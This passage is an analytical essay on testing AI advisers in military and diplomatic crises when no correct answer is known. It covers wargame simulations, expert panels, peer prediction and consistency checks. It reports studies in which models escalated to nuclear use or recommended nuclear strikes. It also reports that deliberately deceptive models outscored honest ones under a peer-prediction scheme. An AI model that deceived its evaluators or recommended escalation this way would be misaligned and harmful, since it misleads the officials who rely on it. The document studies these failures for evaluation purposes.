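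The forecasts could fail badly in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 had often shown restraint, and Claude and Gemini each predicted that it would continue to do so, shortly before it escalated sharply and won. In one final turn, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose an expanded nuclear campaign. Payne had built random accidents into the simulation that sometimes made an action more extreme, and one of these turned GPT-5.2's choice into full nuclear war. A tester can separate Gemini's error in forecasting the chosen move from the effect of the accident, which nobody could have foreseen.

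Claude and Gemini appear to have made the same mistake about GPT-5.2, but the published averages are not enough to tell whether their errors were correlated, because the two models played different opponents from different positions. A tester could measure the correlation by showing both models the same game history up to a given turn and asking each to forecast the adversary's next move. Repeating this across many games would give a joint error rate for such forecasts.

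The tester could also check some judgments about intent, because the simulation recorded each player's private choices and explanations. GPT-5.2 interpreted Claude's habit of going beyond its announced actions as a possible sign of poor self-control, but Claude's explanations described at least some of these moves as deliberate. A model's explanation may not reveal what produced its choice, but State B will usually have even less evidence of what State A's leaders intended.

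### From modeled opponents to real governments

An adviser that predicts a modeled opponent well may still misjudge a real one. Kent described an intelligence service that had some of its own officers and some former Communists act as a mock Kremlin staff. They soon produced faultless Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Kent thought no actual Soviet leader would have considered them. The group had learned to imitate a doctrine, so anyone who forecast its decisions accurately would have learned little about how Khrushchev made his.

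Language models may make this problem worse if the adviser and the opponent learned from similar text. The adviser could then do well by expecting the opponent to reason as it does, which would not help against a leader who reasons differently. Performance did not carry over reliably even between scenarios in Payne's simulation. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Applying the models' error rates to a real government requires assuming that performance carries over between much less similar settings.

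This could mislead State B about whether an adversary will concede. No model in the 21 games chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. A forecaster that never expected an adversary to concede would have been right about this on every turn, but in October 1962 it would have failed to predict that Khrushchev would agree to remove the missiles.

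## Expert judgment as the standard

When no outcome, archive or designer can supply the answer, a tester can ask specialists. State B could give the border file to ten career specialists on State A, then grade both models against the answer most of them choose. The value of that answer depends on the question. If the question is whether State A's leadership intends to attack, the panel's consensus is only evidence, because the leaders' intentions don't depend on the panel's opinion and all ten specialists could be wrong. Whether a phrase in State A's latest note amounts to an ultimatum is closer to a matter of convention. A diplomatic phrase means roughly what trained diplomats take it to mean, so their consensus can define the correct answer.

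Researchers sometimes adopt the second use for convenience. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) examined language models' votes on policy proposals and defined better votes as those closer to expert consensus on five topics, including vaccination and free trade. It also stressed that consensus does not guarantee correctness. The definition does little harm for vaccination, where experts have extensive evidence. If it were applied to State A's intentions, any mistake the specialists shared would count as the right answer.

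### When agreement among experts indicates knowledge

In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that agreement among experts indicates knowledge only when knowledge is the best explanation of it, because experts may also agree when they share a bias or are fighting a common enemy. Three conditions make knowledge the likely explanation. The experts are socially calibrated, meaning that they share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. Their agreement appears to rest on several kinds of evidence that point the same way. They are also socially diverse, so a common employer, ideology or interest is unlikely to account for the agreement.

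State B's ten specialists could fail on every count. One may take "intends to attack" to mean that the president has signed an order, while another may take it to mean that the president would attack if an opportunity arose. Their identical answers would then express different beliefs. The satellite images and the agent's report may come from the same forger, much as the reports on Iraq's mobile weapons plants came mostly from Curveball. All ten specialists may have trained at the same staff college.

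A tester can check much of this without knowing the right answer, by asking the experts what they meant, which items in the file persuaded them and where they have worked. The same checks apply to a panel of models, but Kohli found that choosing models from different companies does not make a panel diverse.

### When agreement defines the answer

Anthropologists worked out the mathematics of the other use. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder published cultural consensus theory, which is meant for a researcher who arrives in a community knowing neither the answers to the interview questions nor which informants are knowledgeable. The researcher estimates both from the informants' agreement, and Romney and colleagues got good results in familiar domains with as few as four informants. The theory assumes that one answer key applies to everyone,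 that informants answer independently once the key is fixed, and that each informant is equally competent on all the questions and either knows an answer or guesses. On yes-or-no questions, this leads to the same equation that recovered three models' error rates from their agreement, 2A − 1 = D1 × D2. Here A is the share of questions on which two informants agree, and D1 and D2 are their competences, the shares of answers they know. The equation is the same, but for Romney and colleagues the key was whatever the community holds to be correct, so a belief that everyone shares is correct by definition.

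Some questions have no such key. When the researchers applied the theory to women in urban Guatemala, the women largely agreed about which illnesses were contagious, but not about which ones called for "hot" or "cold" remedies. State B's question about ultimatums could fail in a similar way. If diplomats from each state agree with their own colleagues on 90% of phrases, but with the other state's diplomats on only 50%, no single key can explain this. With a single key, the agreement within each group would imply that its members know most of the answers, but the agreement between the groups would imply that one group knows none of them. In that case the two states have different conventions, and a model that follows State A's is not making a mistake.

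The assumption can also fail undetected. Nine of State B's ten specialists belong to one school of thought and agree with one another on 82% of yes-or-no questions about past crises. Since 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, and the square root of 0.64 is 0.8, the theory estimates that each of the nine knows 80% of the answers. The tenth specialist agrees with each of the others on 58% of the questions, which gives an estimated competence of (2 × 0.58 − 1) / 0.8 = 20%. But the same figures would arise if the school's shared view were wrong on 40% of the questions and the tenth specialist were right about every one. On questions of fact, the theory therefore measures how closely each person's answers match the dominant school's view.

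### Experts as a comparison group in wargames

Studies of crises have mostly used experts for comparison. In the best-known one, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) were careful not to call the experts' choices correct. They recruited 214 people with government, military, intelligence or academic backgrounds in national security and put them into 48 teams. Each team advised an American president in a fictional confrontation between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The team first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all long since superseded, simulate teams playing the same game.

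GPT-3.5 matched the human teams on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how often the action was chosen, which is a weak test of similarity with only 48 human teams. If closeness to experts defined correctness, the oldest and weakest model would be the best adviser by this measure, although it was also more inclined than the other two to fire on the Chinese vessels. GPT-4 was closest on a different measure. After a de-escalatory first move, it took aggressive action in the second move 73% of the time, compared with 65% for the human teams and 85% and 86% for the other two models.

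All three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, and later to step up domestic defense production. It is unknown whether these differences from one professional community are decision errors, because the researchers designed the game so that no action was best and acknowledged that their players leaned toward an American perspective. A tester who used the experts as an answer key would nevertheless record both as errors. Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark, by contrast, has no human baseline.

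*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six newer models with people in four simulations, including a US–China–Taiwan crisis and a dispute over Greenland. It describes the models as partly diverging from "expert judgment," but the human players were groups of graduate students, and experts had only written the options. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round.

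The six models' agreement with one another was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for any number of raters, and it fell to 0.39 when the students were added as a seventh rater. The drop looks trivial because 15 of the 21 pairs of raters are still pairs of models. If alpha is treated as an average over pairs, agreement between a model and the students is about 0.34, a larger but still modest gap. The bigger weakness is that one group of students played each role, so we can't tell whether a second group would have matched the first any better than the models did.

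Experts can also grade a model's behavior afterward. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) describes a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defense attachés and senior officers. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard with a naval escort, and the game covered about a day of the crisis in five turns. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia then judged whether the model had behaved as Russia would. Wolfe says that their judgment stood in for that of actual Russian officials.

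The specialist judges recognized the model's mix of invented legal claims, deniable sabotage and economic pressure as typically Russian, but they found the model too rational. It made no nuclear threats and never gambled on the other side backing down first. Some of that caution came from the instructions, which penalized escalation. The judges' other concerns differed widely.

The specialists found a real flaw if they are right about the Kremlin. But if Russian leaders are calmer in private than their public conduct suggests, as Miles argues that Soviet leaders were in 1983, the specialists marked down an accurate portrayal. Their praise is also uncertain, because they may have recognized their own profession's description of Russia. The model had probably learned about Russian tactics from published Western analysis, which the specialists would also have read.

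### Two readings of the same gap

The clearest comparison of agreement among models with agreement between models and people comes from mathematics tutoring. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) draws on 100 student errors from tutoring transcripts. Two researchers independently labeled each error with one of five causes, or "not applicable" if the transcript had too little evidence, then settled their disagreements without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 labeled the same errors.

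| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Two models | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| One model and the settled human labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| The models' majority vote and the settled human labels | 0.568 |
| The two researchers, before they settled their disagreements | 0.588 |

Cohn and colleagues conclude that the models share a bias, and the pattern of errors supports this. When the models missed any of the other labels, they most often answered that the student had misunderstood a mathematical idea. Each model declined to diagnose, by answering "not applicable", for only 9% or 10% of the moments, compared with 21% in the human labels. In one case the recording cut out before the student finished, and all three models still diagnosed a misunderstanding. Giving a newer Gemini model the maximum time to reason left its agreement with the human labels at 0.594.

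The last row of the table shows that the two researchers agreed with each other no better than the best model agreed with their settled labels. They had disagreed on 29 of the 100 moments. This suggests another reading, that the human labels may contain many mistakes. If so, even excellent models would match them poorly while matching one another well.

Cultural consensus theory offers a rough way to weigh the two readings. Suppose each rater either recognizes the right label or guesses in proportion to how common the labels are, and call the chance of recognizing it the rater's competence. If two raters' errors are independent, the kappa between them is the product of their competences. The models' average kappa of 0.77 implies a competence of about 0.88 each, and the researchers' 0.588 implies about 0.77 each. The expected kappa between a model and a researcher is therefore 0.88 × 0.77,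 or about 0.67. It should be higher between a model and the settled labels, because discussion presumably removed some mistakes. The actual average was 0.56. Noise in the human labels therefore probably explains only part of the gap, though with 100 moments the margins of error for two of the three models include 0.67.

The calculation doesn't show which side shares the mistakes. The two researchers had worked through more than 500 earlier examples together, so they may have picked up the same habits. For the interrupted recording, the humans were clearly right, because nobody can diagnose an answer the student never finished. The evidence for this is the transcript, not who agreed with whom. A tester with crisis files should look for similar cases, where missing information in the file makes one answer indefensible whatever the truth about State A.

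### Scoring against the spread of answers

Experts who disagree do not have to settle on one label. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) surveyed six cybersecurity professionals, who did not reach a consensus, and then asked six models to answer as those professionals might. The models' answers were consistent, but they varied less than the professionals' answers and were closer to the middle of the scale. Lamparth and colleagues had similarly found that describing all the simulated players as "strict pacifists" or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the models chose.

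A tester can compare the whole distribution of a model's answers with the experts'. For example, five of State B's ten specialists might recommend a public warning, three quiet reinforcement and two a private message. The tester asks each model the question 100 times, adds up the absolute differences between the model's and the experts' shares for each option, and halves the total. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is no overlap.

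| | Warning | Reinforcement | Private message | Distance from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| First model | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Second model | 45% | 35% | 20% | 0.05 |

The first model is perfect when graded against the experts' most common answer, while the second is wrong more than half the time. The second does far better when the standard is the spread of expert answers. If State A's adviser also recommended a warning every time, it and the first model would agree on 100% of their answers, while two specialists picked at random from the ten would agree only 31% of the time. The tester could then report that both advisers leave out the same two options, which single-answer scoring would not reveal.

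Matching the split among experts is a sensible standard for advice, because specialists may weigh the same facts against different goals and recommend different things. It is a poor standard for judging intent, which is a question of fact, because a model that reproduces the split also reproduces the errors of whichever side is wrong. A small panel's split is also an unreliable measure of opinion among all specialists. If 70% of them held one view, a random panel of six would split three to three about 19% of the time. Both models would then appear to depart from the experts in the same direction, as they would with any error in the standard.

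### Paying forecasters to predict one another

Experts may also answer carelessly when nobody can check their answers. Reciprocal scoring is meant to prevent this. It divides forecasters with good records into two separate teams and pays each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question thoroughly and reach the best available estimate has an incentive to do the same.

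Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the incentive on questions that would soon resolve. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups, all of which forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. Another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The third was told that nobody would score its forecasts. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored on the panel and −0.34 for the unscored group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group scored on the panel did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes.

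The experiment is good evidence that people work about as hard to match a panel as to match reality. But the panel's median error was −0.87, so participants who aimed at the panel were also aiming near the truth. The experiment did not test what happens when the panel is badly wrong.

Karger and colleagues then used the method on questions that can never be resolved. In the summer of 2020 they asked two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies. Eleven were single measures, such as a federal mask mandate, and two were bundles. They estimated each policy's effect by subtracting the forecast under that policy from a forecast with no new policy. The two teams never communicated, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings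 of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to a three-week stay-at-home order, the single measure that the forecasters ranked highest.

The forecasts that assumed no new policy could be checked against what happened. The forecasters' pooled median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the official count was just under 379,000. They missed by about 99,000, more than twice the largest effect they attributed to any policy. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by late September. These misses do not prove an evidential error, because they come from a single pandemic and the 2020 count was close to the forecasters' own 75th percentile. But the close match between the teams' rankings did not reveal that their forecasts of total deaths were so low.

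The method fails when both teams share a false belief. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that each forecaster receives a signal centered on the truth, so the best guess about the other team is also the best guess about the world. If everyone's signal has the same bias, the best guess about the other team includes that bias. If the border file supports a 20% chance of attack but both teams read it as 70%, everyone who reports 70% gets a perfect score. A forecaster who notices the misreading is penalized 0.5² = 0.25 for reporting 20% and can avoid the penalty by reporting 70%. In a survey after the COVID-19 exercise, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though usually not by much.

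The proposed safeguard is to choose forecasters whose records show little bias. Those records come from resolved questions, so the safeguard again relies on the transfer assumption. Karger and colleagues also describe a variant for debates about China, in which forecasters predict what each of four schools of thought will say. State B could ask its models to predict separately what a panel of hawks and a panel of doves will say. That would test whether a model understands both cases, but it wouldn't establish which is right.

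### Answers more common than people expect

Drazen Prelec proposed another method in 2004, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

log(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted earn positive scores. A second score rewards accurate predictions, so that respondents have no reason to misreport what they expect.

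For example, six of the ten specialists say that State A intends to attack and predict that 80% of the panel will agree with them. The other four say it does not and predict that 65% of the panel will disagree with them.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A intends to attack | 60% | 73.6% | log(0.60 / 0.736) = −0.20 |
| State A does not intend to attack | 40% | 25.0% | log(0.40 / 0.25) = +0.47 |

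The minority answer wins, which makes sense if the four have noticed something subtle, such as bridging equipment that the brigades left behind. They know that many colleagues will have missed it, whereas the six who made the obvious reading expect nearly everyone to agree. Prelec's original aim was to encourage honesty. He proved that if there are many respondents and they interpret evidence according to the same underlying probabilities, honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no respondent gains by lying while the others are honest. In 2017, Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same comparison to choose the answer most likely to be true.

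When all ten specialists share a false belief and expect unanimity, the actual and predicted shares are both 100%, and everyone scores log(1) = 0. These scores neither reveal the error nor suggest that the belief is correct. Unlike reciprocal scoring, the method can favor a correct minority whose size the majority has underestimated, but it can also favor a mistaken one. If the four had seen a forged report that the State A president had canceled the attack, and knew that few colleagues had read it, they could have given the same answers and predictions, and the method would still have favored their answer.

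### Peer prediction among language models

A third party can make the predictions instead of the respondents. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score a language model without needing the correct answer. They measure how much the model's answer helps another model, the predictor, guess what a third model said. If the predictor gave the third model's answer a probability of 40% beforehand and 80% after reading the first model's answer, the first model scores log(0.8 / 0.4) = 0.69. If the probability falls to 20%, it scores −0.69.

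The method worked well in some tests. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. Retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the predictor had only 135 million parameters. In a comparison on about 37,000 questions, larger and generally better models earned higher scores.

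The correlation between average scores and accuracy varied greatly by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models may start from more similar assumptions in scientific subjects. Reading an adversary's intentions is more like history than physics, so a tester has little reason to expect that a high peer-prediction score indicates a correct reading.

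Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of four participants were deceptive. When only one was, the method penalized it. When two or three were, and the predictor had 7 billion parameters, the deceptive participants outscored the honest ones. With a much smaller predictor, the method still favored honesty when two were deceptive, and gave mixed results when three were. They say their theorems do not cover collusion.

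Models can share a false belief without colluding. In the theorems, a participant is honest if it reports its own answer, whether or not that answer is true. Three models that sincerely treat every exercise as cover for an attack are therefore honest, and the guarantee does not exclude them. Suppose a fourth model correctly says no attack is planned. The predictor starts at 50%, and after reading one model's answer it gives an 80% chance that another model's answer is the same. Each match adds log(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 to a model's score, and each mismatch subtracts 0.92. When each model is scored against the other three, a mistaken model gets 0.47 + 0.47 − 0.92 = 0.02, while the correct one gets −2.75 because it matches none of the others.

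Written explanations could soften this result. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. If the fourth model explained that most readers would mistake the exercise for preparations, its answer would help the predictor anticipate the other three. They scored the models' full reasoning in their experiments, so an informed dissenting answer had some chance of scoring well.

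### Models that have read the experts

Specialists on State A have usually published books and articles, and the models have probably learned from many of these works. A model that matches the panel may therefore be repeating the panel's published views. Scoring against the panel would then hide any mistake in those views. Scoring against the spread has the same weakness, because a model may have learned how often each position appears in the literature.

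Reciprocal scoring makes the problem worse, since a model can get a high score by recalling what experts usually write, without assessing the file. Two models trained on the same texts would both score well, and their agreement would reflect their shared training data. With the Bayesian truth serum, models can similarly get high scores for their predictions by learning from the literature how experts divide. If the models themselves form the panel and each correctly predicts that the others will give the same answer as it does, their answers all score close to zero, whether right or wrong.

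Peer prediction offers some protection, but how much depends on the predictor. Suppose the literature treats canceled leave as a sure sign of war. A predictor that has learned this may already give a 90% chance that another model will forecast an attack, so a model that repeats this view and raises the figure to 95% scores only 0.05. A predictor that has not learned it might start at 50%, and the same answer would score 0.64. The small predictors that were best at catching deception may therefore also reward received opinion the most.

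Recruiting specialists who have never published, such as retired officials, would help only if their views differ from the published ones. A more direct check is to invent a crisis where the experts' usual rule fails, such as the earlier case in which State A mobilizes but the correct chance that it is aggressive is only 46%. The tester could give that case to the specialists and both models, and separately ask each model to predict the specialists' answer. If a model predicts 70% for the specialists but answers 46% itself, it can reproduce their doctrine without applying it where it fails. If the specialists and both models all answer 70%, the tester has found a mistake that grading against the specialists' answers would have missed.

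## Tests that need neither an outcome nor a counterfactual

Contradictory answers can expose a model's mistake. Suppose State B gives its adviser the border file and asks, "Does State A intend to attack?" The adviser answers yes. In a separate conversation with the same file, State B asks, "Is it false that State A intends to attack?" The adviser again answers yes. One of the answers must be wrong, and State B can tell this without waiting for an outcome or consulting a panel.

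A consistency test looks for contradictions by checking whether answers obey a rule that correct answers must obey whatever the truth is. It counts a broken rule as an error. This makes it a counterfactual-free design, meaning it scores judgments without anyone knowing what would have happened under a different choice.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the general method. The tester finds questions whose correct answers must stand in a known relation, then checks whether the model's answers do too. If they don't, at least one answer is wrong. One example is chess programs, which play too well for people to reliably grade a single evaluation. But even a beginner knows that rotating a board without pawns leaves each player's chances unchanged, as long as castling is impossible. The program Leela Chess Zero usually obeyed rules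 like this, but in rare cases its estimate of a player's winning chances changed by up to 69%.

Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. An oracle is a way to determine a program's correct output, and many programs have none. For example, a tester may be unable to verify that a route planner has found the shortest route between two cities, but if no road is one-way, the tester can check that the shortest route back is equally long. Testers call this metamorphic testing, and Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of it.

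The method also works for advice. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model denied bail to the original suspect but granted it when the record was worse. Few judges would defend that pattern, even if they disagreed about who deserves bail. State B could add a report of field hospitals to a crisis file in the same way. If its adviser recommended mobilizing after reading the original file but waiting after reading the more alarming one, the adviser would need a good reason for doing less when the danger was greater.

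### A 70% chance of attack and a 50% chance of none

Suppose the adviser puts the chance of an attack at 70% and, in a separate conversation, puts the chance of no attack at 50%. Let p be the chance of attack that the file supports. The first answer is too high by 0.7 − p. The file supports a 1 − p chance of no attack, so the second answer is too high by 0.5 − (1 − p), which equals p − 0.5. When the tester adds the two errors, p cancels out:

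(0.7 − p) + (p − 0.5) = 0.2

At least one answer must therefore be too high by 0.1 or more, whatever the file supports.

| Chance of attack that the file supports | Error in "70% attack" | Error in "50% no attack" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +50 points | −30 points |
| 50% | +20 points | 0 |
| 60% | +10 points | +10 points |
| 70% | 0 | +20 points |
| 90% | −20 points | +40 points |

The contradiction sets a minimum size for the error, but State B cannot tell which answer is wrong, or even whether the adviser exaggerates the danger. Both answers overstate the chance of an attack if the file supports 20%, and understate it if the file supports 90%.

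No single event can refute a 70% forecast. But because the adviser's two answers contradict each other, we can tell before anything happens at the border that the adviser has made an evidential error somewhere. The contradiction could also change what State B does. If its policy were to reinforce the border whenever the chance of attack exceeded 60%, it would send troops after asking the first question but not after asking the second.

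### More rules of probability

A bettor could make a guaranteed profit from this adviser. Suppose it would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if State A attacks, and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if State A does not. The bettor sells it both tickets for $1.20, pays out $1 on whichever ticket wins, and keeps 20 cents. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used a more elaborate version of this guaranteed profit to measure violations of ten rules on a common scale. Three of the rules are easy to apply to the border example.

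| Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|
| An event cannot be more likely than something it implies | 40% that all four brigades cross, 30% that at least one does |
| The chance of two events together is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first | 50% that State A calls up reserves, 60% that it attacks if it does, 45% that it does both (the product is 30%) |
| An overall chance lies between the chances under each condition | 10% chance of attack if State B issues a warning, 30% if it does not, 40% overall |

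The last two rules test conditional judgments, which the Canadian study of intelligence forecasts had to leave unscored. They do not show whether a warning would work, so an adviser could follow both perfectly and still be wrong about deterrence. State B may issue warnings mainly when the danger is already high, so the chance of an attack given a warning can differ from the warning's effect.

Paleka and colleagues also asked whether consistent forecasters are more accurate. On one set of resolved questions, forecasters that broke the multiplication rule more badly tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92. Violations of the rule about an event and its opposite predicted accuracy much less reliably. The correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on another set, where forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be slightly more accurate. The study compared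 a limited range of forecasters, and some of the positive correlations probably arose because stronger models were better at both tasks.

Later models follow the easy rules more often. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on rules linking the possible outcomes of a single event, such as that only one team can win a tournament. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 related questions separately, with access to news searches. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100% (root mean square).

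Yuan and colleagues then compared ways of repairing the forecasts. Two methods removed every violation. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set of numbers improved the Brier score by 2.8%, but using a language model with no special training for the task made it 4.0% worse. Removing every violation therefore did not guarantee better forecasts. The most accurate method used a model trained to compare the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts. It left some violations in place but improved the score by 9.3%, or by only 2.7% when the researchers withheld the reasoning. State B should likewise go back to the evidence when its adviser contradicts itself, because it cannot tell from the numbers alone which answer is bad.

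### When two models break the same rule

If two advisers contradict themselves by giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question and its opposite, and both give that same answer, they must share a mistake. Suppose the advisers to State A and State B both answer yes to "Does State A intend to attack?" and yes to the opposite question. "Yes" is correct for only one of the questions, so both advisers are wrong about the other, although State B does not know which one that is. If one adviser had said yes to both questions and the other had said no to both, they would have been wrong about different questions.

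State B can count the contradictions the advisers share to get a minimum number of joint errors, which agreement alone could not provide. But the advisers may share only a habit of saying yes, so State B still would not know whether they both exaggerate the danger.

With probabilities, the same pattern proves less. Suppose State B's adviser gives 70% for an attack and 50% for no attack, while State A's adviser gives 50% and 70%. Each adviser's answers total 120%. If the file supports a 50% chance of attack, each adviser is exactly right on one question and 20 points too high on the other, but they err on different questions. If the file supports 60%, State B's adviser is 10 points too high on both questions, while State A's is 10 points too low on the first and 30 points too high on the second. In either case, each adviser's answers are too high by 10 points on average. The tester has therefore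 measured how far both advisers lean toward "yes," but hasn't shown that they misread State A in the same way.

Li, He and Li (2026) found a real case of this in *Beyond Calibration*. They compared Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three possible labels. For each label, they asked both models for the probability that it applied and the probability that it did not. When Qwen wrote out its probabilities, the two added up to more than 100% for both models, by an average of 5.4 points.

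The researchers could locate the source of the excess without knowing any right answers. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so the average probability should be one third for "the label is X" and two thirds for "the label is not X." Both models leaned toward "yes" by about the same amount overall, but Jev overrated the plain statements by 4.7 points and the negated ones by only 0.7, while Qwen overrated the plain statements by 0.9 and the negated ones by 4.6.

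The results also depend on how a model's answer is extracted. When Li and colleagues calculated Qwen's probabilities from how likely it was to begin its reply with "yes" or "no," its totals fell short of 100% by an average of 26 points. On this measure, Qwen and Jev largely agreed on which plain statements were likely (their probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.87), but they tended to contradict themselves in different places (the sizes of their contradictions correlated at only 0.18).

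All of this holds only if the tester's questions are exact opposites. "State A will attack" and "State A will withdraw" are not exact opposites, because the brigades might stay where they are. Two sound advisers could each give that pair probabilities that total well below 100%, and the tester would record a fault in both advisers when the fault was in the questions. To guard against such mistakes, Yuan and colleagues checked 150 computer-written sets of related questions by hand and found no faulty ones.

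### Changes that should not matter

Other tests alter something that should not affect the answer, such as the wording of a question, and check whether the answer changes. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, gave three small models 24 invented situations, each with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue. Switching the question from one outcome to the other caused a discrepancy two to ten times as large as rewording it. Testing only paraphrases would have made the models seem much more reliable than they were.

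Imel and Qi also took 80 answers to each version of a question, and the averages still did not add up to 100%. If State B's officials always phrase the question as "Will they attack?", asking it 80 times will not remove a lean toward "yes."

Changing the language can have a much larger effect. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear-armed state in the last round of a contest with a state that could not retaliate. The instructions told the models to win and did not mention casualties. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. If the right advice does not depend on the language, many of those answers were wrong, but the test cannot show whether Claude was too willing to launch in English or too reluctant in Japanese.

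Two models can also respond to the same change in opposite ways. In a version where the nuclear power was already winning, switching from English to French lowered Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40% to 0% but raised Gemini Pro 3.1's from 53% to 100%. Switching to Japanese lowered both rates, to 0% for Claude and 13% for Gemini. Touchent ran each version only 30 times, but these gaps are too large to be chance. They also complicate the worry about rival states using the same model, since officials who question it in different languages may get different advice.

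GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in at least 93% of runs in every language and scenario. It would easily pass a test for consistency between languages that Claude Sonnet fails, so a government that used only that test to choose between them would pick GPT-5.2, even though it nearly always recommends launching.

### The same nuclear question, five times

The largest study of this kind on crisis questions is the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, each with a fixed list of options and no correct answer. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to avoid escalating, to threaten or use conventional force, and to threaten or use nuclear force. The other scenarios concerned arms control, stopping another state's nuclear program (non-proliferation) and acquiring nuclear weapons (proliferation).

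The scenarios left the acting state blank. Filling in different states and adding sentences that changed the framing turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, giving about 380,000 responses.

| Subject | Scenarios | Prompts on which all five runs agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | 43% |
| Arms control | 25 | 65% |
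| Non-proliferation | 25 | 63% |
| Proliferation | 25 | 99% |

If each escalation prompt has exactly one best option, these disagreements set a minimum error rate. At least four of the five runs agreed on 67% of escalation prompts. Exactly four agreed on 24%, and at most three agreed on the other 33%. Even if the most common answer was always right, one run in five was wrong on the 24% and at least two in five were wrong on the 33%. The minimum error rate is therefore 0.24 × 20% + 0.33 × 40%, or about 18% of all escalation responses. This minimum does not apply if several options are equally good, because alternating between them is not an error.

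On 24% of escalation prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek did this on 42% of prompts, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from those prompts. An official who asked DeepSeek only once might therefore get a recommendation for a nuclear threat that it would not repeat if asked again. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, giving the same answer in every run on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of responses.

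Shuffling the options also exposed a bias toward the second option. On arms control questions, which had two options, Llama chose whichever came second 65% of the time. The same rate would result if it always picked the second option on 30% of the questions, regardless of their content. Claude, DeepSeek, ERNIE, GPT and Qwen also favored the second option, though less strongly. If the researchers had always listed refusal to cooperate second, the models would have appeared to share a bias against arms control.

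In a smaller check, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and in 14 of 24 about arms control, all 14 of which proposed conditional cooperation. Repeating the original question could not have shown that an option was missing. If conditional cooperation was the right answer, a model limited to the original options could give the same wrong answer five times.

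### Exchanging the states

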